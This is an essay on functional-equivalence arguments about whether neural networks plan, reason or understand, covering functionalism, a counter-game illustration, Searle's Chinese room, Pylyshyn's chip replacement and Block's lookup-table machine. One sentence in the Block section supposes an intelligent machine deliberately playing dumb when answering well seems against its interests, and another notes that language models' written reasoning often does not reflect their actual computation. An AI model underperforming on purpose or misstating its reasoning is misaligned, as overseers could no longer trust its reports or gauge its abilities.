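# Functional-equivalence arguments about whether neural networks plan, reason or understand

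## The argument and the terms it depends on

Functional-equivalence arguments, found in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science, conclude that if a system can plan, reason or understand, it can still do so after one of its parts is replaced with a different part that does the same job. Philosophers developed these arguments with brains and digital computers in mind. The arguments are now relevant to artificial neural networks, which match people on many tasks that call for planning or reasoning but differ from brains in material and layout.

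An artificial neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another using many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the units after it. In a feedforward network, the numbers pass once from the first layer to the last. In a recurrent network, some results of one pass become input to the next, so the network carries forward a set of numbers called its hidden state. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a recurrent network with 1.29 million adjustable numbers that plays a box-pushing puzzle; its three layers run three times before every move. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly, over many examples, until the outputs improve. No programmer writes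 down the steps, so nobody can tell from the source code whether a trained network works through alternatives or has merely stored good answers.

The arguments rest on functionalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), this is the view that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour, whatever the state is made of. Including other mental states separates functionalism from behaviourism, which tried to explain the mind through dispositions to behave alone. A man who believes it will rain may leave his umbrella at home because he likes singing in the rain, so his belief doesn't predict his behaviour without his desires. Hilary Putnam's early version of functionalism drew on computing and identified mental states with the states in a machine table, which is a list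 of instructions of the form "in this state, with this input, go to that state and produce that output".

Functionalism goes together with multiple realizability, the claim that one kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts Putnam's 1967 argument that mammals, birds and octopuses all seem capable of pain, although their nervous systems differ so much that they are unlikely to have a single physical kind in common. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor added that ordinary functional kinds, such as mousetraps, also have no single physical make-up. Multiple realizability is weaker than a replacement argument needs, because it allows that some system unlike a brain could plan but leaves open whether any particular one does.

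### The argument and its third step

The argument about planning runs as follows.

1. System S plans.
2. System S\* differs from S only in having parts that do the same job.
3. Whether a system plans depends only on what the swap preserves.
4. So S\* plans.

"Reasons" or "understands" can replace "plans" throughout. The argument's form is valid, and few will dispute step 1 when S is a person. Engineers and neuroscientists can check step 2. The argument depends mainly on step 3, which is a claim about what planning is. The meaning of step 3 also depends on the grain, the level of detail at which one compares the two systems.

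At the coarsest grain, only outputs count. S and S\* are input-output equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input, and step 3 then means that planning is nothing more than giving the right outputs. A finer comparison includes the steps of the algorithm. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems strongly equivalent when they run the same algorithm on the same basic operations, and at this grain step 3 makes planning a kind of procedure. A still finer comparison includes the causal relations among the parts. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, describes a system at this grain by its number of components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which every state depends on earlier states and on inputs. He calls this pattern functional organization, whatever the parts are made of, and in other writings causal topology.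 One still has to choose what counts as a part, since a brain can be treated as two interacting hemispheres or as billions of neurons. Chalmers was arguing about conscious experience, so anyone who applies his grain to planning still has to defend step 3 for planning.

A finer grain of equivalence makes step 3 easier to believe but step 2 harder to satisfy. A functionalist will grant that a neuron-for-neuron duplicate of a planner plans, but no current network is such a duplicate. Matching people's outputs is easier, but most functionalists would reject step 3 if equivalence required only that. The argument fails if its defender establishes step 2 for outputs and then relies on step 3 being plausible for causal relations.

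This slip is easy to make because authors use the same terms for equivalence at different levels of detail. *AGI as Second Being* (2025) defines functional equivalence as indistinguishable input-output relations and says functionalists consider these sufficient for intelligence, a view closer to behaviourism. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) states that functional equivalence requires more than matching outputs and rules out a table that covers only the inputs observed so far, but the measure it proposes is one of behavioural similarity. The use of "strong equivalence" has also changed. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), Richardson, Varlet and colleagues give Pylyshyn's standard for it the new name "hard equivalence", because they think a brain and a language model are unlikely ever to meet that standard, and keep "strong" for a looser similarity of process.

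The philosopher Chris Eliasmith (2002), in *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, found an equivocation in an older functionalist argument. It uses "computational system" both for Turing machines, idealized computers that completely describe computations in the abstract, and for physical things that compute, which are the things that have minds. Eliasmith also objected that sameness of function leaves out speed. Two machines may compute the same function for telling friend from foe, but if one takes under a second and the other nearly ten minutes, the slower one will answer too late. This example seems to count more against careless job descriptions than against functionalism, since a job description can include a time limit. But as Eliasmith recognized, each added requirement leaves fewer different systems that can do the same job.

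### Three players and a pile of counters

A small game shows how much methods can differ even when they produce the same output. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21; whoever takes the last counter wins. Ferguson, in *Game Theory*, solves the game by working backwards from the end. With one, two or three counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four left, every move lets the opponent win. With five, six or seven left, the player can leave four. With eight left, every move leaves five, six or seven. The winning strategy is therefore to leave a multiple of 4 each turn, starting by taking one counter to leave 20.

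Player A searches by following every legal move, every reply to it, and every reply to that, down to the empty pile. It then chooses a move after which the opponent cannot force a win, or takes one counter if every move loses. Player B has a table with 21 rows, one for each pile size, and reads off the move. Player C divides the number of counters by 4 and takes the remainder, or one counter if the remainder is 0. The three make identical moves from every pile, so they are input-output equivalent in the full sense, but they do very different amounts of computation. There are 223,317 ways for a game to run from 21 counters to none. Unless A remembers the positions it has already solved, it goes through all of them before its first move, while B reads one row of its table.

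An engineer could replace A's subtraction routine with a stored list of differences. The new part would have the same local inputs and outputs, the rest of A would be unchanged, and A would still search. This is component replacement, as is Chalmers's imagined swap of a neuron for a silicon chip with the same local function. Replacing all of A with B is whole-system substitution, which guarantees only that the outputs stay the same. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), which is about experience, uses this second kind of substitution, in which another program computes the same function in a different way.

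The boundary depends on how large a component may be. A contains a routine that takes a pile and returns whether the player to move can win. Storing the routine's results for piles up to 4 makes A search a little less, and storing them for piles up to 12 makes it search much less. With results stored for piles up to 20, A only tries its three opening moves and looks up the result for the pile each one leaves, and one further step turns it into B. Every replacement preserves the local inputs and outputs, and it is hard to say which one ended the planning.

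Changing the rules immediately distinguishes the players. If they can take up to four counters, a player should now leave a multiple of 5 counters in the pile.

| Counters left | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right move, 1 to 3 allowed | all lose | 1 | 2 | 3 | all lose | 1 |
| Right move, 1 to 4 allowed | 4 | all lose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With 9 left, the right move changes from taking 1 to taking 4. A needs only a longer list of legal moves. B needs a new table, because in 12 of its 21 rows the old entry now turns a winning position into a losing one. C needs a new formula, the remainder after division by 5. The fault can stay hidden for a turn, because the old move from 21 is still correct. Other rule changes require a different kind of formula for C. Ferguson works out the game in which players may take one, three or four. There, the piles to leave are those with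 a remainder of 0 or 2 after division by 7, while A again needs only a new list.

Psychologists draw nearly the same distinction between planning and habit. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes a habitual system that stores the average reward of each action in a look-up table, which takes little computation but is inflexible, and a planning system that uses a causal model of its surroundings, which requires a computationally demanding tree search. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* explains that such a model lets an animal work out what a change implies before experiencing the consequences. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* describes a test that suddenly makes an outcome worth less, for example by satiety, and checks whether behaviour adapts quickly or only after new experience of the reward. The same test can be applied to the counter game. If the rules change so that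 whoever takes the last counter loses, A needs only a new score for the empty pile, while B and C go on leaving multiples of 4 when they should leave 1, 5, 9 and so on.

Such tests are good evidence about mechanism, but they do not refute someone who thinks that outputs alone determine whether a system plans, reasons or understands. That person can fairly reply that the rules were also an input. A took in a pile and a list of moves, while B took in only a pile, so the two were never equivalent over the wider set of inputs. B could be made to match A by adding 21 rows for the new game and 21 more for the next variant. For any finite list of variants, some table will cover them all. The philosopher Ned Block extends this idea to a table of whole conversations in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*.

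### Which of them planned

Block distinguishes two ways of defining water. We can define the word by reflection alone, as the colourless liquid in lakes and oceans, or we can investigate the substance and define it as H₂O. Most definitions of planning in neural network research are of the first kind, which is fine as long as they are explicit.

Taufeeque and colleagues give a minimal definition of a plan as a sequence of future actions. A system has a plan if it holds such a sequence, however it came by it. They reserve the word "search" for generating several candidate plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set a more demanding standard for planning. An agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when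 it acts. It must predict consequences somehow, but it doesn't need a separate, explicit model of the environment. They note that this is close to usage in classical AI, where planning is a search for actions that lead to a goal, and in neuroscience, where it is the choice of actions by the desirability of their outcomes.

By the demanding standard, A planned, but B and C did not. By the thin standard, B is a borderline case because its table contains a reply to every pile but no ordered sequence, and B uses only one row at a time. C stores no future actions. All three count as planners only if making good moves towards a distant win is enough.

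If A filled in B's table, then A planned for B by doing the search in advance. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, call it background planning when an agent uses a model of its environment during training to improve its later choices, and decision-time planning when it uses the model at the moment of acting. Bush and colleagues mean only decision-time planning. *When to Plan* (2026) describes a working pair much like A and B. A reactive policy, which goes straight from observation to action, learns by copying the output of A\*, a standard search program. Another trained policy decides at each step whether to use the reactive policy or A\*. If planning takes a lot of computation, the reactive policy is the better choice except in cases very far from its training, which is also where B's table failed.

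"Reason" has a thin sense at least as old as Thomas Hobbes, who held in 1651 that reasoning is "nothing but reckoning". C reckons with a single division, so it reasons in Hobbes's sense. A more demanding sense requires that the steps produce the conclusion and that the reasoner revise them when they fail. Richardson and colleagues take a similarly demanding view, holding that intelligence consists in the process of attempting, failing and revising. They also complain that the written reasoning of language models often does not reflect the computation behind the answer. A tries lines of play and discards the losing ones, but it never decides which problems are worth working on, which is one of the seven features Richardson and colleagues attribute to the process. A standard strict enough to exclude the table may therefore exclude A too.

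*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes a functional sense of "understand", in which a system understands if it can use what it knows appropriately in a range of tasks, from human understanding, which is tied to having a body and experiences. Nobody would credit the three players with the experiential kind, and a replacement argument could establish it only by first showing that whatever does the same job also has the experience. A does best in the functional sense, because it can use a new list of moves immediately. But a mathematician who has proved why a player should leave multiples of 4 knows without searching that the player should leave multiples of 5 once the limit rises to four. A always finds the right move without representing the rule about multiples, and C applies the rule for multiples of 4 but lacks the proof that would let it adjust to a new limit.

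## 1950 to 1980: replaced neurons and the Chinese room

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by how well they converse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes his test, a computer counts as intelligent if it can pass for human in typed conversation. The test compares only outputs, the coarsest grain of comparison. Good conversation might be evidence of intelligence, in which case learning how the machine works could overturn the verdict. A stronger reading is that intelligence consists entirely in conversing well, so nothing inside the machine could matter.

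Two years earlier Turing had written a chess program in plain English for a person to carry out by hand, an arrangement he called a paper machine. The operator doesn't need to know how to play chess, or even that "N–QB7" is a move. If the moves are good, something seems to be playing chess well, but it is unclear whether that is the operator, the instructions or the two together. The later arguments about understanding depend on the same uncertainty.

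### Putnam's functional isomorphism

Hilary Putnam compared systems in much finer detail than Turing did. In papers from *Minds and Machines* (1960) to *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975), he developed the idea that two systems have the same psychology if they share a functional organization. He called two systems functionally isomorphic if we can pair the states of one with the states of the other in a way that preserves the functional relations among them. For example, if state B always follows state A in the first system, B's partner must always follow A's partner in the second.

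For two machines that follow machine tables, the condition is easy to write down. Let δ(s, i) be the state that comes after state s when the input is i, and let δ′ be the corresponding rule for the second machine. A one-to-one pairing f of their states is an isomorphism if

f(δ(s, i)) = δ′(f(s), i)

for every state s and every input i, and if paired states produce the same outputs. Player A from the counter game, running on a laptop, could be isomorphic to A as a clerk carries it out with pencil and paper. Player B could not be isomorphic to either, because looking up one row involves no states to pair with the many positions that A works through.

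Putnam thought that isomorphic systems have the same psychology because psychologists explain actions by citing beliefs and desires and the ways these lead to one another. If a theory of this kind is true of one system, it is also true of any isomorphic system once we substitute the names of the corresponding states. This holds even if one system has a brain and the other has an immaterial soul, and Putnam remarked that people could just as well be made of Swiss cheese. By 1975 he no longer believed that a person's psychological states were simply states in a machine table, but he still held that isomorphic systems share a psychology.

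The conclusion follows only if psychological theory covers everything that understanding requires. A theory that describes only functional relations will hold for both systems. If understanding also depended on the chemistry of neurons, the theory would still hold for both, but only one would understand.

Many researchers in artificial intelligence used a looser standard than Putnam's. The reasoning behind the classical programs, as Paul and Patricia Churchland reconstructed it in Scientific American (1990), establishes only input-output equivalence. On this reasoning, a machine's material is not essential to the function it computes, because the program fixes the function. The architecture doesn't matter either, because different architectures running quite different programs can compute the same input-output function.

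### A population that acts out a brain

Critics of functionalism looked for systems that had the right organization but that it seemed absurd to call minds. An early case is a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The protagonist concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

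Ned Block's version, published in 1978, imagines giving every citizen of China a list of telephone numbers. At a set time, the citizens who serve as inputs call everyone on their lists. Anyone whose phone rings then calls everyone on their own list. The callers say nothing, because only the pattern of calls matters. The lists make this pattern match the pattern of activation among the neurons of someone who is, for example, in pain. If functional relations determine a system's mental states, the population as a whole is in pain, even though no individual feels any. Block thought this implausible enough to count against functionalism.

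Block was mainly interested in felt experience, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, his case can also be applied to understanding language. It is less persuasive there. A nation with a headache is a strange idea, but Mickevich's students did produce a translation, and people routinely say that a ministry or a company has planned something. Judging a system by how its parts look is also a problem. In 1984 the philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and that the neurons, wrongly, found it incredible that their joint activity could produce a mind that understood English. Even if all of them thought in Chinese, Cole would still understand English and not Chinese.

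### What happens in the Chinese room

Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs gave the same answer using a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) gave the name "strong AI" to the view that such a computer literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand it. He argued against this view by imagining himself doing the computer's work.

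1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can identify the symbols only by their shapes.
3. He receives a third batch and further English rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call what he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.
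5. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.
6. Eventually he becomes so quick, and the rules so good, that native speakers of either language cannot distinguish his answers from their own.

Searle understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones, even though he has done everything the computer does with the Chinese stories. He concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. The English stories are a useful control because they rule out the possibility that he is bad at reading stories.

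If Searle described the example correctly, it defeats the stronger reading of Turing's test. But he stressed that he was claiming more than that different procedures can give the same outputs. He argued that a person could follow any formal procedure a programmer chose without understanding. So even a computer that was strongly equivalent to a Chinese speaker, in Pylyshyn's sense of running the same algorithm, would not understand Chinese just by running it. Searle also tried to keep the debate from becoming one about degrees of understanding. He understood French less well than English, and German less well than French, but he wrote that the computer's understanding was "zero".

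Ten years later, Searle restated the argument with three axioms in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* The axioms are that programs are formal, or syntactic; that minds have contents, or semantics; and that syntax is neither the same as semantics nor sufficient for it. He concluded that programs are not sufficient for minds. Strong AI's defenders can accept the first two axioms, so the argument depends on the third, whose support comes largely from the Chinese room.

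### The systems reply and memorizing the rules

The most common objection is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man in the room does not. The system consists of the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the man's role in it is like that of a computer's central processor.

Searle answered by supposing that the man memorizes the rules and the symbols and does all the calculations in his head, so that the whole system is inside him. The man still doesn't know which Chinese word means hamburger. Searle argued that the system cannot understand what the man does not, since it is only a part of him. He added that if having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, the stomach would also understand, because at some level of description it processes information.

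The weak point is the inference that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist at Berkeley, observed in a commentary published with Searle's paper that systems often run inside other systems with fewer abilities. For example, a computer's hardware may be unable to sort a list, although a program running on it can. Wilensky suggested asking the man, in Chinese, whether he understands Chinese. The rules would produce an indignant yes. Asked in English, he would say no. Wilensky took these to be answers from two systems, only one of which was the man.

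Cole strengthened this rejoinder by extending the conversation beyond restaurants. Suppose the people outside ask in Chinese how tall the speaker is, where he lives and what he had for breakfast. The answers will not describe Searle, and his memories and beliefs will play no part in producing them. If running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle. Cole added a second program that answers in Korean, describing different memories and denying any knowledge of Chinese. The two characters are incompatible, so they cannot both be identical with the one man who runs the programs. This version is known as the virtual mind reply because it attributes the understanding to a new mind that the running program creates, rather than to the man or to the man together with his papers.

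Searle held to his position in his published response to the commentaries, saying that as long as no meaning attaches to the symbols, producing the Chinese for "Of course I understand" shows nothing. In a letter that Daniel Dennett quoted in The New York Review of Books, Searle insisted that bits of paper add nothing to the neurophysiological powers of a man's brain. Dennett replied that Searle had misunderstood the objection, since nobody had claimed that the larger system gives special powers to the man by himself. The physicist Roger Penrose sided with Searle. He found it very implausible that a person carrying out a procedure could create a disembodied understanding that has no effect on that person's awareness.

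Dennett and Wilensky seem right that a man's ignorance of Chinese does not rule out that something he implements understands it, just as a neuron's ignorance of English does not show that the brain's owner is ignorant of it. But Searle was also right that the systems reply gives no reason of its own to think that anything in the room understands. Wilensky conceded this, and claimed only that the room is no counterexample if something other than an ordinary person can understand. Step 3 of the replacement argument is therefore unproved at the level of the algorithm, but the memorized rules do not refute it.

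### The brain simulator and the water pipes

Some of Searle's critics accepted that Schank's program was too simple. They proposed one that simulates the sequence of neuron firings at the synapses of a native Chinese speaker listening to stories and answering questions about them, with many processes running in parallel if necessary. They argued that if this machine does not understand the stories, it is hard to see why the speaker does.

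Searle found it odd that defenders of strong AI should say this, since they had claimed that one could explain the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then imagined replacing the computer with a man who operates a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up in an English program which valves to open and close, and after the right sequence of "firings" the Chinese answers come out. Searle thought it absurd to say that the man, the pipes or the two together understand Chinese. The man could also do without the pipes and work through all the firings in his imagination. In Searle's view, the simulation copies the formal structure of the firings but not their power to produce mental states, which is what matters about them. He later compared it to simulations of burning gasoline, which cannot drive a car,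 and of a stomach, which cannot digest a pizza.

Wilensky answered that a simulation keeps some properties of its original and loses others. A simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar, but a program that simulates a pocket calculator does give correct sums, because adding is just getting the right result from the right numbers. Whether a simulated brain understands depends on whether understanding is more like making sugar or adding. The pipe example can't settle this, because a reader's reaction to it will depend on which view they already hold.

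The real and imagined pipes also differ in their causal relations. In real pipes, water flowing through one connection might open the next, as one neuron excites another. A man who imagines the pipes only works out what would happen. Even Searle's real pipes differ from a brain, because a man uses a program to decide which valve to turn, and much of the causation therefore depends on him. Someone who thinks understanding depends on the causal relations among the parts could agree with Searle about the imagined pipes and still hold that pipes connected in the right way would understand.

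Searle's answer to the Churchlands, who defended networks of simple units modelled on the brain, has a similar difficulty. He imagined a gym full of English-speaking men who know no Chinese, each doing the work of a node or synapse in such a network. The Churchlands replied that a large enough gym might have mental features that none of its members has, just as a brain has mental features that its neurons lack. Searle allowed that this was possible but said it would have nothing to do with computation, because a single man in a room can carry out any computation that the gym can. He is right about the computation, but it does not follow that the man also reproduces the gym's causal relations, so the argument does not answer those who think these relations are what matters. Searle's claim that the room also refutes strong AI for neural networks returned decades later in the debate over language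 models.

### Pylyshyn's chips

All of Searle's examples replace the whole system. Another of the commentaries, *The 'causal power' of machines* (Pylyshyn, 1980), changed the debate by replacing one component at a time. Suppose surgeons replace more and more of your brain cells with integrated circuit chips, each programmed to keep the input-output function of the cell it replaces. You would go on talking exactly as before. Pylyshyn argued that, on Searle's view, you would still eventually stop meaning anything by what you said. Other people would still hear words, but for you they would be only noises that the circuits caused you to make.

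Pylyshyn found this consequence astonishing and gave it as a reason to reject Searle's view. He held that a symbol's meaning does not depend on its material. He listed three accounts of what makes a symbol refer to something: the material that embodies it, its role in the system's behaviour, and its causal connection with past events. He attributed the first to Searle and thought the other two were compatible. The chips preserve every symbol's role and do not change the patient's past or surroundings, so the patient's words keep their meaning on either of those two accounts.

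Pylyshyn did not claim that a program is always enough. When a computer only shuffles symbols, a programmer is largely free to interpret the same states as numbers, letters or words. Functionalists must therefore explain what fixes one interpretation rather than another. Pylyshyn suggested connecting the machine to the world through sensors and letting it interact freely with people and things. It was then no longer obvious to him that much freedom of interpretation would remain. The patient with the chips already has eyes, ears and a history of using words, so the case for understanding is much stronger for the patient than for the Chinese room.

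Pylyshyn also argued, less convincingly, that the material cannot be what matters, because the man who memorized the Chinese rules has a normal brain and still does not understand Chinese. Searle could reply that a brain's causal powers are necessary for understanding Chinese but not sufficient. The man has those powers, since he understands English, but he has never learned Chinese.

Pylyshyn had joked about looking for meaning in samples of brain tissue, implying that Searle treated it as a substance. Searle rejected this in his published response in 1980, writing that the brain both causes mental states and realizes them in its structure. Whether a particular machine has causal powers equivalent to a brain's is an empirical question, he argued, and running a program does not guarantee that it has them. He also denied that adding sensors would produce understanding, because even if the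 symbol for egg foo yung is causally connected to egg foo yung, the man in the room does not know that. This argument again infers that the system doesn't understand because the man doesn't, so it has the same problem that the systems reply exposed.

The philosopher John Haugeland tested Searle's view with a different kind of replacement. He imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons are stopped from firing by a thin coating, and a tiny demon that makes up for it by stimulating each neuron as if its neighbours had fired. Haugeland argued that she still understands Chinese, although none of her neurons has the right causal powers any more. Searle agreed that she understands, but said that her neurons keep their powers and only need some help from the demon. This concession makes it harder to say what the powers are, because the demon now passes the signals, which is all that neurons do in most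 neuroscientific explanations of speech.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle described three possible outcomes of replacing a patient's neurons with silicon chips. In the first, the chips preserve both mental life and behaviour. In the second, behaviour stays the same while conscious experience gradually disappears. In the third, mental life continues but no longer produces behaviour, so the patient is conscious but paralysed, and the doctors conclude that the patient has no mental life. Searle used these cases to argue that mind and behaviour are causally linked, and that either could in principle exist without the other.

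Papaioannou (2010), in the mailing list post *The symbol grounding problem in strong AI*, quotes a case in which a patient's conscious experience shrinks as doctors replace his visual system with chips. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice report a red object. Papaioannou objects that this would be possible only if the patient were thinking with something other than his brain. The chips send the remaining neurons the same signals the old cells would have sent, so these neurons behave as they would in a sighted patient, and nothing in the brain is left to produce the new thought "I'm going blind".

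The objection works against this version of the case. Searle could avoid it by saying that the experience fades without the patient noticing. Chalmers later built his own argument about neuron replacement around that possibility. Searle could also deny that any chip would reproduce a neuron's signals perfectly, but only experiments could settle that claim, and it would drop the assumption that the chips do the same job.

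The disagreement between Pylyshyn and Searle about the powers of neurons is fairly narrow. Pylyshyn thought that a neuron contributes to meaning only through the signals it sends in response to those it receives, so anything that responds in the same way could replace it. Searle assumed that neurons also produce mental states through their specific biology, and that a replacement could match all their signals without producing those states. He did not think that only neurons could produce them, and considered it an open question whether silicon could think. He compared the requirement to an electric engine, which needs at least the power of a gas engine to drive a car as fast. But engineers can measure an engine's power by what it drives. If a power of neurons changes no signal, it also changes nothing the patient says or does, so no test of behaviour could reveal its loss. Pylyshyn's view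 has the advantage that one can check whether a replacement meets its condition. That does not make it true, but Searle gave no independent way to tell which replacements had the extra power.

### Understanding, experience and search

The arguments concern different capacities. Block's callers and Searle's patient going blind are about experience. The Chinese room, the water pipes and Pylyshyn's chips concern understanding, or more exactly intentionality, the property of being about something, as a thought can be about Manhattan. Searle said in 2010 that the room had shown that a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 1980 argument does not directly support the claim about consciousness. Someone who separates understanding from consciousness could hold that a program understands without being conscious, or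 that a robot is about as conscious as a dog but understands no language.

Wilensky suspected that readers' reactions to the Chinese room were really about experience. The claim that a computer knows something hardly troubled him. He found it harder to accept that a computer believes something, and much harder to accept that it feels love or pain. All of these states can be about something, but the ones he found harder to accept involve more feeling. He added that the argument would work just as well against a simulation of vague anxiety, which is not about anything. Experience may explain some of the room's appeal, but not all of it. Searle's complaint that he doesn't know which symbol means hamburger is about meaning, and it would stand even if understanding a word involved no experience.

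These arguments challenge the claim that a program understands more than the claim that it searches. The philosopher Roland Puccetti, also commenting on Searle, imagined a man at a console who has never heard of chess. The man picks letter-and-number combinations by rule, rejecting those with a low score and following up those with a high one. Puccetti concluded that neither the man nor a chess program that works this way understands chess. His evidence included a position in which the program CHESS 4.5 had only a king left against a king and a pawn. A player who sees that the king can capture the pawn knows immediately that the game is a draw. The program had to look three half-moves ahead to find this out, and in a tournament it would have looked about twelve ahead for the same result.

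Puccetti's example is good evidence that the program lacked a general grasp of the game. But the program still searched in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense, and so would a confused man at a console who carried out the same steps.

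## 1981 onwards: the lookup table that converses like a person

Searle did not say how complicated the program in his room was, so a critic could always suspect that a better program would understand. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, chose a program so simple that almost nobody would say it thinks, and argued that it could still converse perfectly. He turned a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy into an argument about what intelligence is. They had observed that a machine with a complete dictionary of responses would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without matching our usual idea of it, as Shieber (2007) notes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*.

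### The definition Block attacked

Block used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. He started from Turing's test but removed the human judge, because people are easily fooled. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, so a remark about someone's father produced a stock question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore generously assumed that someone could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning a judge or intelligence.

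Block also replaced the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so. A paralysed person cannot reply, and an intelligent machine might play dumb if it believed answering well was against its interests, but both have the capacity. He called the result the neo-Turing Test conception, which defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

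This definition is harder to refute than a behaviourist account of pain. An actor could show every sign of pain without feeling any, but it seems that nobody could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. Block designed his machine as a counterexample that would pass for intelligent without being so.

1. Programmers consider every string of sentences that people could type in an hour. The number of strings is enormous but finite.
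2. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might answer as one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

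In a smaller version, the programmers store a tree with one reply to each remark the judge could make at each point. Either version replies sensibly to anything, so the definition counts it as intelligent. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of for that conversation.

Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant himself. Block thought the machine was unintelligent because it did almost no processing of its own, not because its replies came from other people. He held that it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it.

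### Richness of processing without human likeness

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. Two systems could therefore behave alike in all actual and possible circumstances although only one is intelligent. On this view, step 3 of the replacement argument fails if equivalence covers only outputs, because a table could give the same replies as Aunt Bertha even though she thinks and the table does not.

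Block argued that a system can be intelligent without processing information as people do. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds psychologists discover work differently from ours. For example, people might draw inferences directly from sentences in their own language, while Martians first translate them into a logical notation. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. His lookup-table argument rules out at least one kind of processing but leaves many others acceptable, so it gives no reason to dismiss a neural network merely because it differs from a brain.

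Block admitted that he couldn't say what the missing "richness" of processing is, though he suggested that it might involve general principles of learning and problem solving. He could still refute the definition, just as we don't need to know what life is to reject a definition of it that implies paper clips are alive. But we would need an account of richness to judge less extreme cases, like the counter player that does a single division.

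Block presented his conclusion as support for people who doubt functionalism, because functionalists could no longer argue that internal differences are irrelevant to intelligence when they don't affect behaviour. But the conclusion doesn't refute functionalism, which considers the relations among mental states as well as behaviour. Aunt Bertha's beliefs combine with her desires and other beliefs to produce her replies. The table only has a position in a list, so a functionalist can agree with Block that it doesn't think.

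### The size of the table

Suppose the judge has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and opens with a prompt of 100 words. The table needs a row for every possible prompt:

50,000¹⁰⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could hold a row, only one row in every 10³⁹⁰ would fit. Most of the prompts are gibberish, but the machine must reply sensibly to gibberish too. If only one prompt in 10¹⁰⁰ needed a row of its own, the table would still have 10³⁷⁰ rows. Adding a second prompt of the same length squares the original number of rows, to about 10⁹⁴⁰.

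Block made a similar estimate for an hour's conversation. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and a conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. He replied that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. Defining intelligence as a capacity for sensible conversation is a claim about the concept, so a single coherent counterexample refutes it, even if nobody could ever build the machine.

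At a conference in 1978, Dennett proposed that intelligence would be better defined as the capacity to reply sensibly in a way that avoids an exponential explosion, in which each extra step of a task multiplies the resources it requires. Block answered that Dennett had already conceded the main point of Block's argument by adding a condition on internal processing. Block also described machines that meet the condition but arguably don't think, including one that calculates the paths of all the particles in your body and types whatever your fingers would type. The suggestion that such a machine doesn't think was close to Searle's view of simulated brains. By 2002 Block was less confident of it, and he told Shieber that some of what he had written about such simulations went too far.

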